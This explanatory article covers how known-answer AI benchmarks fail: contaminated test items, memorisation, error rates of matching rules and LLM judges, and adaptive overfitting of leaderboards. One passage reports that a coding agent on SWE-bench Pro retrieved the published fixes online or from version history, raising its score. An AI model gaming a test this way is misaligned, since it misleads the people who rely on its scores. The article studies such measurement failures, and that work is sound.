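# Memorised test items and unreliable checkers: how known-answer tests fail and how to test them

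## What is a known-answer test, and what is a checker?

A known-answer test is a set of questions whose right answers its makers recorded in advance. An examiner puts the questions to a person or a machine, compares each reply with the recorded answer and reports the share that match. School exams with an answer key work this way, as do most of the tests that AI researchers call benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep-learning boom to a neural network's 2012 win on one benchmark, the image-classification test ImageNet. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside testers advice from nine countries and the European Union on running automated tests.

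A score on a known-answer test is valid only if the system had not seen the questions before and the checker correctly compared its answers with the recorded ones. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) reviews work on test questions that appear in training data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic marking.

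An item is a test question with its recorded right answer, the reference answer. A checker is whatever decides whether a response is right. Terms vary a good deal between these writers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls an item a "task" and a checker a "grader". Gupta and Joshi call a checker a "verifier".

### From a question to a score

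*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps to solve. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The task is to find how many cookies each person gets, and the reference answer is 6.

A language model receives the question as text and returns a few sentences of working as its response: four batches of 24 make 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. A checker then accepts or rejects the response. The checker in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses a search pattern to pick out the last number in the response. It accepts the response if that number exactly equals the reference answer and rejects it otherwise. The last number here is 6, which matches the reference answer,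 so Beth's item counts as solved. The researchers put 1,000 GSM8K questions through this procedure, and the score is the share of responses accepted.

A rule of this kind checks only the last number in a response. A response that adds four batches to two dozen and gives "6" passes because 6 is the correct answer, and Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. The makers of the test decide whether such a response counts as right, and they usually judge by the final answer alone. The rule can also reject a correct response. If the working is perfect but the last sentence remarks that 6 cookies each is a fair division among 16 people, the checker takes 16 as the answer and rejects the response.

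People read the score as an estimate of how often the model would solve school arithmetic problems in general, including problems it has not been given. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimating generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy is an inference from a sample, and *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) warns that what holds in a sample may not hold in the population behind it.

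A test score can be wrong partly by chance. For a score of 65% on 100 items, the standard error is the square root of 0.65 × 0.35 / 100, or about 4.8 percentage points; on 1,000 items it is about 1.5 points. Longer tests reduce this error, but they don't correct for a model that already has the answers or a checker that accepts wrong ones, because both faults raise the score however many items there are.

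The traditional way to ensure that test items are new is to split the data into a training set and a test set. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that developers may do anything they like with the training set, and their results are then ranked on the test set. Cobbe and colleagues set aside about 1,000 of their problems as a test set. They also avoided problems that share a template or differ only in superficial details, since a test item that closely resembles a training item is hardly new.

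Three terms describe how a test can fail to be new. Contamination means that test items, or close equivalents, appear in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. Memorisation means that the model has stored an item and can reproduce its answer without working it out. Adaptive overfitting means that scores rise because developers used earlier scores on the same test to guide later choices, even though no answer leaked.

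Beth's item is contaminated if the training text included a web page with the question and its answer. The model has memorised the item if it can produce the 6 without doing the division. A contaminated item isn't always memorised, since a model can train on a page and retain nothing useful from it. Adaptive overfitting can happen without such a page. If a team tries fifty versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions and keeps the best scorer, it has partly selected for luck on those questions. According to a Google blog post on machine-learning competitions, the problem starts when a team changes its model because of a score it has seen, since from then on the model depends on the test data.

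### Four kinds of checker

The pattern that found Beth's 6 is a matching rule, the simplest kind of checker. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the strictest version, in which the output must be identical to the recorded answer. This suits a task such as labelling a tweet positive, negative or neutral, but it suits mathematics less well, because "1/2" and "0.5" are different strings for the same number. Many matching rules therefore convert both answers to a common form before comparing them, or allow a numerical tolerance.

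Two correct computer programs may have hardly a line in common, so the checker runs the response against software tests instead of comparing it with a reference answer. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public Python projects, works this way. According to Anthropic's description, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed.

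An LLM judge is a language model used as a checker. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a mathematics question, the reference answer and the answer extracted from a response, and asked whether the two answers were equivalent. Under its instructions, GPT-4o did not have to solve the problem itself. For open-ended questions, which have no single reference answer, testers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of what a response must contain to earn each mark.

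The remaining kind of checker is a person. Descript, whose AI agent helps users edit video, first graded the agent's work by hand. To cut costs, it later switched to LLM judges, using criteria from the product team and periodically comparing the judges' grades with human ones. Anthropic rates matching rules and software tests as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. It considers human graders the standard of quality, though slow and expensive. LLM judges can grade free-form answers, but their grades can vary from run to run and need calibration against human grades.

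### Truth against verdict

All four kinds of checker sometimes reject right responses and accept wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 responses, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the checker accepts 57 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. It has then rejected 3 right responses and accepted 8 wrong ones.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is right | 57 | 3 | 60 |
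| Response is wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The 8 accepted wrong answers are false positives, and the 3 rejected right answers are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, 8 out of 40, or 20%. The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, 3 out of 60, or 5%. Because the checker accepted 65 of the 100 responses, the model's measured score is 65%, although its true score is 60%.

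For an answer checker, "positive" means that it accepted an answer as right. For a contamination detector, which looks for test items a model has already seen, "positive" means that it flagged an item as seen. A false positive from a contamination detector is therefore a flagged item that the model hasn't seen.

The same arithmetic works for any model. Write *p* for the true share of right answers, *a* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the false-negative rate. The checker accepts a share 1 − *b* of the right answers and a share *a* of the wrong ones, so

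reported score = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

With the numbers above, this gives 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.65. Gupta and Joshi use the same formula. The factor 0.75 is the discrimination gap, which is the share of right answers that the checker accepts (95%) minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts (20%). Statisticians call it Youden's index.

Under this formula, the same checker overstates the scores of weak models and understates those of strong ones. A model with a true score of 70% gets a reported 72.5%, and one with a true score of 90% gets 87.5%. At 80% the two kinds of mistake cancel, so the reported score is also 80%. The checker also shrinks the differences between models. The 70% model's true lead of ten points over the first model becomes seven and a half. If the discrimination gap were zero, every model would score *a*, whatever its ability. These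 results assume that the checker has the same error rates for every model, which is often untrue. Gupta and Joshi find that a checker's errors shift as the model under test improves.

The denominator of a published error figure needs checking. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that an LLM judge produced 168 false positives and 81 false negatives on responses to 500 mathematics items. It gives these as 33.6% and 16.2%, which are shares of all 500 items. The false-positive rate in the sense used above is at least 40%, because the 81 false negatives were correct responses, so at most 419 responses were wrong, and the judge accepted 168 of those.

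The rows of the table refer to the true answer, but a reference answer is only someone's record of it and can be wrong. One of the three sample GSM8K items printed in Cobbe and colleagues' paper has a wrong reference answer. In it, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 cans out of 36 and leaves 14. The recorded solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the total, so it counts 25 cans and gives the answer as 11. A checker that compared responses perfectly with this reference answer would reject 14 and accept 11. Cobbe and colleagues estimated, after quality control, that fewer than 2% of their problems contain errors serious enough to break them.

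### Testing a model and testing a checker

Filling in the table requires knowing which of the 100 responses were right. In ordinary use nobody knows this, which is why a checker is needed. Measuring a checker's error rates takes a different kind of known-answer set. In a test of a model, each item is a question and the recorded answer is its solution. In a test of a checker, each item consists of a question, its reference answer and a response, and the recorded answer is the correct verdict on that response, accept or reject.

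*From Accuracy to Robustness* includes a test of this second sort. The researchers collected one model's responses to mathematics questions from several datasets, used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and applied several matching rules to the responses. The rule from Verl, a software library for training models, accepted 92% of the right answers in one dataset and 78% in another, so its false-negative rates were 8% and 22%. It accepted almost no wrong answers in either dataset.

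The record in that test came from GPT-4o, a checker that can itself be wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore wants testers to compare automated verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. People can be wrong too, and Anthropic's criterion for a good item is that two experts working independently would reach the same verdict on it.

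A known-answer set for checkers is as easy to learn as one for models. A published set of responses and correct verdicts can end up in an LLM judge's training data. A matching rule has no training data, but its author can fit it to the set by hand. *TinyV* (2025) lists a typical failure, in which a matching rule could reject "f(x)=2x" because the reference answer, "f(x) = 2 x", has different spacing. An author who sees this case will add code to strip out spaces, which improves the rule. But if the author also patches every other failure in the set, the measured error rate falls to zero and no longer shows how the rule will handle new notation.

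The International Network's remedy is to tune on some items and report results on others. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final figure. It advises testers not to look at the last group until they have finished tuning. The advice is written for tests of models, but it applies to every part of the procedure that testers adjust along the way, including the checker.

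## How do test items get into a model, and when do they raise its score?

Setting test items aside for a final measurement doesn't take them off the web, where developers gather most of their training text. Items also reach models through question-and-answer collections that developers add to the training data, rewordings and translations, and searches a model runs during the test.

### Where the leaks come from

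Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches large collections of web text for test items and publishes the share it finds. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the share is 13.2% in the Pile and 28.4% in DCLM-baseline, two collections that developers use for training, and between 9.0% and 13.5% in six web snapshots from 2025. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it is 0.0% in both training collections. When a coding test draws on public bug reports, the repaired code is public too, so models can train on it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives training on the published solutions as one reason for dropping the benchmark.

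GPQA is rare on the web, but its test questions still got into the training data of Soofi S, an open German and English model that a German research consortium released in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium trained the model partly on reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, to teach it the format of tests. The developers' software selected questions labelled "train". GPQA has no practice questions, and its page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face labels the test itself "train", so the model was trained on reworded test questions in English and in machine-translated German.

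Outsiders noticed the GPQA questions in the training data after the release, because the consortium had published that data. The leak hadn't stood out during training, when the model's GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4, a gain in line with those on other tests. Measuring how much of that gain came from the leak would require training a second model in the same way without the GPQA questions. The developers instead withdrew the result, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) leaves GPQA out of the model's overall scores.

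Leaked test items can raise a model's score even when the model saw them only in translation. In a 2024 experiment, Yao and colleagues trained a model further on translations of English benchmarks into other languages, and its scores on the English originals went up (described in Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026, *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*).

A model with tools can also find the answer during the test. Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, studied this on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software bugs that the projects' own programmers have since fixed. According to Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in its "max" setting scored 87.1% under the usual conditions. It scored 73.0% after Cursor cut off the internet and removed each project's version history, which sometimes still held the later fix. Because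 Cursor made both changes at once, the 14-point drop can't be attributed to internet access alone. The model found the fix online in 57% of 731 runs and in the version history in 9%. These shares come from a language model that read the transcripts without knowing which runs had passed, and Jain gives no error rate for it.

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in the same comparison, while Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its model lost the most. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* independently describes both channels as open to any agent with unrestricted command-line access, unless testers add safeguards. The size of the gap also depends on the instructions. Jain saw more attempts to find the fix when the prompt told the model to keep working without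 stopping.

### From a leaked item to a higher score

How far a leak raises a score depends on how many items leaked and on how much the model gains from each. Write *f* for the share of items the model has met, *p*_seen for its success rate on those and *p*_unseen for its success rate on the rest. Then

observed score = *f* × *p*_seen + (1 − *f*) × *p*_unseen.

Suppose a model would solve 60% of MMLU without any leak, but its training text contained 28.4% of the items. If it retained nothing useful from them, its accuracy on the leaked items, *p*_seen, is also 60% and its score is correct. If it answers every leaked item correctly, its score is 0.284 × 1 + 0.716 × 0.60 = 0.714, which is 11 points too high. The inflation equals *f* × (*p*_seen − *p*_unseen), where *f* is the fraction of items leaked and *p*_unseen is the accuracy on the rest, so a count of leaked items sets only an upper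 limit on the inflation. This calculation assumes that the leaked items are no easier than the others and that seeing them doesn't help the model answer the rest.

Cursor's figures are well below the upper limit. By Jain's count, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55% of all runs, yet closing both channels lowered its score by only 14 points. If closing them changed the outcome only for items where the model had retrieved the fix, it still solved about three quarters of those items without looking anything up.

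A model can also store a test item without scoring higher because of it. In 2022, Magar and Schwartz mixed labelled examples from several language tasks into a model's general training text. As Schaeffer and colleagues recount, Magar and Schwartz called storing an example "memorization" and using it to score higher "exploitation". Exploitation increased with the size of the model and with the number of times an example appeared.

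### How many copies it takes

In their own experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the gap between how well a model memorises test items and how much its score rises as a result. They used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with 5,000 test items and a worked solution for each. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, with between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The training text was educational web pages with 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of the whole test set shuffled in. For each model size, they fixed the total amount of text at 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so extra copies replaced web pages.

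The researchers also tracked the loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to each token of the recorded solution. The loss falls as the model memorises the text. With up to 10 copies in the training data, scores stayed close to those of clean models, but at around 100 copies they jumped to the maximum.

The loss moved much earlier. For each number of copies, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

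loss = *E* + *C*₀ × *C*^(−α),

where *C* is the computation spent on training, *E* is the loss that would remain however large *C* became, and *C*₀ and α are fitted constants. Without contamination *E* was 3.594. Almost every contaminated model had a loss below that, even with a single copy of the test set. If the curve holds far beyond the sizes they trained, one leaked copy lowered the loss further than any amount of clean training could. At 316 copies *E* was down to 0.0347. A model with one copy nevertheless solved hardly any more problems than a clean one. It had stored part of the solutions, but too little to write them out.

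The researchers then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one reworded with the same numbers and the other with the same wording but new numbers and answers. Models with up to 316 copies in their training data scored between 0% and 0.04% on both versions, about the same as clean models. Their high scores on the original items therefore came from stored text. But the clean models could solve almost nothing either, so this result can't show how a leak affects a model that already has some mathematical skill.

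Writing out a stored solution is fragile, because one wrong token can throw off everything after it. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of 99%, it completes a solution of 100 tokens 37% of the time and one of 400 tokens only 2% of the time. In most of the models the loss fell as the solution went on. Schaeffer and colleagues approximate the loss at position *t* as *r* + *A* × *t*^(−α), where *r* is the part that never goes away and *A* and α are again fitted constants. Adding up the losses gives the chance of completing a solution of *T* tokens:

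*P*(*T*) ≈ exp(−*r*(*T* − 1) − *A*(*T*^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)).

When *r* is clearly above zero, this chance shrinks exponentially as the solution gets longer. When *r* is close to zero and α is 1 or less, it shrinks more slowly but still tends to zero. When *r* is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the losses shrink so quickly that even a very long solution keeps a fixed chance of being reproduced in full. Only heavily contaminated models met this last condition.

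Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, makes memorised solutions harder to reproduce. At temperature 0 the model always writes the most likely token. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer and cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. In the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same change removed about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it at 400 tokens.

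Fine-tuning is a further round of training on selected examples. When done on MATH's separate training set, it lowered the loss on the original test for models with fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10 and raised the loss with more than 10. On the renumbered problems, however, it lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The heavily contaminated models were getting better at unfamiliar problems while losing their stored solutions to familiar ones, so a developer who watched only the original test would have concluded that fine-tuning had harmed them.

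### Why the same leak can be strong or negligible

Most developers train their models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Google DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended for a fixed compute budget. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models at up to 16 times that ratio, adding new web text but no further copies of the test. The extra text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised it for models that had seen enough copies of the test. The threshold was 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and one copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

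Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found the same dilution in multiple-choice tests. They pooled questions from seven benchmarks, kept 10,000 out of the training data and inserted the others 4 to 144 times each. They measured the effect of the leak as the difference in accuracy between inserted and excluded questions. In a model of 124 million parameters trained at twice the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. At 15 times the ratio, 12 copies had no detectable effect. The effect grew with model size. With 7 billion tokens of training text, four copies added 5 points for the 124-million-parameter model and 20 points for one of 1.6 billion parameters.

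Bordt and colleagues attribute the dilution to forgetting, the gradual overwriting of old examples by new ones. In one run, they inserted the questions early and then trained only on clean text. After another five times the Chinchilla amount, even questions that had appeared 144 times gave no advantage. They also trained a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on benchmark questions four times, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain.

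A replication shows that the timing of a leak strongly affects how much it raises the score. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), which shares an author with the original study, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at seven times the Chinchilla ratio and spread the leaked questions evenly through the run. Four copies of each question raised the score by about 1 point, while 144 copies still raised it by 19. Forgetting had removed almost all of the small leak's effect but only weakened that of the large one, which kept recurring during training.

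*The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's capacity and incentive to explain why one copy of a test lowers the loss dramatically in one study while twelve copies have no detectable effect in another. Capacity is the number of parameters. Incentive is how much memorising the test would reduce the model's loss over the whole training text, which depends on the share of that text taken up by test items. Twelve copies take up a share 7.5 times smaller at 15 times the Chinchilla ratio than at twice the ratio, so memorising them would reduce the overall loss much less.

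The share of training text that 100 copies make up also varies widely between models. One copy of the MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies are about 21% of the training text for Schaeffer and colleagues' smallest model and about 2% for their largest. They would be about 0.001% of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta reportedly used for Llama 3 70B.

The effect also depends on the kind of test. For a 774-million-parameter model at the Chinchilla ratio, Bordt and colleagues found that four copies of multiple-choice questions raised accuracy by 15 points. Four copies of 10,000 such questions make up about 0.013% of that model's training text. Ten copies of MATH made up a larger share, 0.2%, of the text for Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model, but its score barely changed. To benefit from having seen a multiple-choice item, a model only has to rank one short option above a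 few others, while on MATH it has to write out a coherent solution.

None of these thresholds applies directly to the models that leading companies release. Llama 3 70B, already an old model, has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the MATH experiments. Larger models memorise more from each exposure, and they can solve many of the problems without having seen them. The stage of training at which the leak occurs also matters, because a few hundred items are a negligible share of trillions of tokens of web text but can be a noticeable share of a fine-tuning set with thousands of examples.

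### The same problem in other words

Exact copies are the easiest leaks to find. A semantic duplicate has different wording from the test item, but a model that learns to solve it can solve the test item too. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning lists within lists into one plain list. A training document with a function that does the same job in mostly different code is a semantic duplicate.

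Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such duplicates in the published training data of Olmo 3. They searched 1% of the data from the main training run and all the data from later stages, 260 gigabytes in total. They converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test item, they took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of training texts and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash decide which were duplicates. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecked the pairs Flash had flagged.

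Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest matches in each training dataset. For CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, 76% of items had one. The researchers also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data from a late training stage; the Olmo team has since fixed this. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories.

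Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some true duplicates. In 190 pairs they labelled by hand, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task formed part of the other. But it also accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, and these false positives raise the figures because an item counts as duplicated if any one of its candidates passes. If each non-duplicate independently had a 1% chance of passing both judges, 63% of items with 100 wrong candidates would appear to have a duplicate. The MBPP figure is fairly safe from this error, since about 40% of the candidates there were duplicates. The CodeForces figure depends much more on the second judge. A firmer number for CodeForces is 28.4%, the share of items whose single closest match was a duplicate.

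Standard filters caught very few of these pairs. Developers usually search for shared strings, such as 13 words in a row or 50 identical characters. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the pairs they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The test was difficult because the Olmo team had already cleaned its data and had presumably removed the easy cases. Still, string matching alone will leave most rewordings in place.

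### Gains on items the model never saw

To find out whether semantic duplicates raise scores, the researchers randomly split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original items from both halves. The results below show accuracy in per cent, with the most heavily altered semantic duplicates used for MuSR and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

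| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Exact copies, seen half | Exact copies, unseen half | Semantic duplicates, seen half | Semantic duplicates, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |

On MuSR, the model improved about as much on unseen items as on seen ones. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the copied items, while semantic duplicates helped with both the seen and unseen halves. On ZebraLogic, by contrast, paraphrases had little effect, and a more heavily altered set of puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. ZebraLogic's "unseen" half also wasn't truly unseen, since Olmo 3 had already trained on about half the benchmark. Fine-tuning on texts that had similar embeddings but weren't duplicates brought no substantial gain on MuSR or MBPP and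 lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic, so a shared topic doesn't explain the results.

These gains undermine the mixture formula's assumption that leaked items don't affect success on the other items. After fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR's items, *p*_seen was 87.5% and *p*_unseen was 87.9%, so the formula shows no inflation, although the score had risen by more than 21 points. A tester who removed the leaked half and rescored the model would report 87.9% as the clean result. Removing contaminated items corrects for stored answers, but not for what the model learned from those items about the rest of the benchmark.

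Whether this learning makes the score misleading depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The higher MuSR score is accurate as a measure of skill at MuSR-style stories, but if MuSR is supposed to measure reasoning in general, the gain should also appear on other reasoning tests. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that it mostly doesn't, and call the pattern shallow generalization. Their evidence is thin. For MuSR, the comparison test was TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when random guessing gives about 24%, so a real improvement might not have shown up. The comparison test for ZebraLogic consists of science questions. For MBPP they used HumanEval, another set of programming exercises, and accuracy on it rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a real improvement in programming.

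Half a benchmark is a lot of test material to train on, so the researchers also tried to reproduce a realistic amount. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on 10,000 ordinary examples and the other on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of 125 items. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated versions scored higher than the clean ones on the other 125 items, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 11.4 for its Qwen3.5.

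The duplication rate is realistic only for each item on its own. It comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are common in programming texts, while MuSR had no natural duplicates in the data. Because the duplicates of all 125 items were in the same small set, MuSR-style puzzles made up 5% of it. The Olmo 3 result is also less steady than the other two. Halfway through training there was no difference on the unseen items, and part of the final lead came from a fall in the clean version's accuracy from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen models showed a clear lead by the halfway point, so they are better evidence that a modest number of rewordings can raise scores on items that never leaked.

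## How can a test set be overfitted when its answers stay secret?

Adaptive overfitting needs no leaked text, because each score depends on the hidden answers and so gives away a little information about them.

### The luck of the best score

Suppose a team tests 20 systems, each with a true score of 70%, on the same 1,000 items. Their measured scores vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. The team then reports the highest score.

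The highest of *N* scores stays below some level only if all *N* scores do. If the systems' errors are independent and the scores roughly follow a normal curve, the probability of this is Φ(*z*)^*N*, where *z* is the level's distance above the true score in standard errors and Φ(*z*) is the share of the normal curve below *z*. The average height of the best score, again in standard errors, is therefore

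∫ *z* × *N* × φ(*z*) × Φ(*z*)^(*N*−1) d*z*,

where φ is the density of the normal curve. For *N* = 20 the integral is 1.87, and 1.87 × 1.45 = 2.7. The team can expect to report 72.7%, although the winning system would average 70% on fresh items.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The excess grows slowly with the number of systems, from 1.54 standard errors for 10 systems to 2.51 for 100. It is smaller when the systems tend to fail on the same items. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

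The 20 systems could also be one language model with 20 different prompts. For this case, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeatedly splitting the items, choosing the prompt on one part, scoring it on the other and averaging the results. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds in simulations that correcting winning scores reduces their inflation, but nearly tied models remain hard to rank. If two systems have true accuracies of 70.5% and 70% and make independent errors, the better one scores higher on a 1,000-item test only about 60% of the time.

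### Sixty per cent with no skill

Picking the best score uses the feedback only once, and someone who combines many scores can overfit the test much more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with *n* yes/no items whose answers are secret. The version here differs slightly from the paper's in that it flips bad guesses instead of discarding them.

The attacker submits *k* lists of random yes-or-no answers and sees the score of each. If a list scores below half, the attacker flips every answer in it, which puts its score as far above half as it was below. The attacker then submits a final list that gives each item the answer most of the *k* lists now give.

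A random list scores one half on average, with a standard error of 1/(2√*n*). Its average distance from one half, in either direction, is √(2/π) times that error, or 1/√(2π*n*). After flipping, each list therefore has a probability of 1/2 + 1/√(2π*n*) of being right on any given item, which is only 50.4% with 10,000 items.

Among *k* such lists, the expected number of correct votes on an item exceeds half by *k*/√(2π*n*), while chance spreads the number with a standard deviation of about √*k*/2. Dividing the first by the second puts the majority √(2*k*/(π*n*)) standard deviations on the right side. Near its middle, the normal curve adds about 1/√(2π) of probability per standard deviation, so the final submission scores about

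1/2 + (1/π) × √(*k*/*n*).

With *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 1,000, this is about 60%. On any other items the same submission is guesswork and scores 50%. The table compares the attack with keeping the best of *k* random lists. It uses the full normal curve because the short formula gives values that are too high when *k* is close to *n*.

| Random lists scored on 10,000 items | Expected score of the best list | Expected score of the majority vote |
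|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

The middle column grows slowly because nobody used the scores to build the lists. For *k* systems fixed in advance, Blum and Hardt give the standard bound: the probability that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*). The largest error is therefore on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). For 1,000 systems and 10,000 items, there is a 95% probability that every score is within 2.3 points of its true value. The majority vote exceeds this bound with a single adaptive step, since only the last submission depends on earlier scores.

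Rounding the published scores offers little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that their attack works as long as the scores are accurate to within 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of test items. For 4,000 items, that is 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, was rounding scores to five decimal places.

### Rationing the feedback

The damage depends on how much the scores reveal. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) measures this in bits. If all the feedback a developer receives fits into *B* bits, at most 2^*B* feedback histories are possible, and each leads to one next system. The bound for systems fixed in advance then applies with 2^*B* in place of *k*. The attacker above used 1,000 bits, one "above half" or "below half" per list. For 10,000 items, the bound allows an error of up to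 19 points, and the attack produced an error of 10.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is the reusable holdout, which lets the analyst do anything with the training set but reach the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each system, the algorithm compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it only confirms that the training score holds, which reveals fewer bits about the held-out set than returning a score would. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. (The paper's introduction says that the noise goes on the training score, evidently a slip, since the analyst already knows that score.) Each noisy score returned uses up part of a fixed budget.

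The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for giving answers that barely depend on any single record. It lets the analyst ask a number of questions exponential in the held-out set's size *n*, provided that the analyst overfits no more than about *n*² times. But the answers are less precise. With a threshold of two points, a system that scores 75% in training and 73.5% on the held-out set gets the same confirmation as one that scores 75% on both.

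Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards, which need to show only the best result so far. The organiser fixes a margin, say one point. If a new submission beats the current best by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the old best score stays. If a team has 80% on the board and submits a system that scores 80.6%, it still sees 80%. If its next attempt scores 81.3%, it sees 81%.

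With a margin of η, a score can improve only about 1/η times between 0 and 1, so recording a history of *k* submissions takes roughly (1/η) × log(*k*/η) bits instead of *k*. A smaller margin shows finer progress but reveals more about the secret answers. With the best margin, the error in the leading score is of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), however participants use the feedback. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce this error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*).

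The guarantee is weak for 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions. The theorem limits the error to 16 points with 95% certainty, which is worse than the 10 points gained by the majority vote. The guarantee becomes more useful as submissions increase. For a million submissions, the limit rises only to 19 points, whereas a majority vote over a million scores would recover practically every answer.

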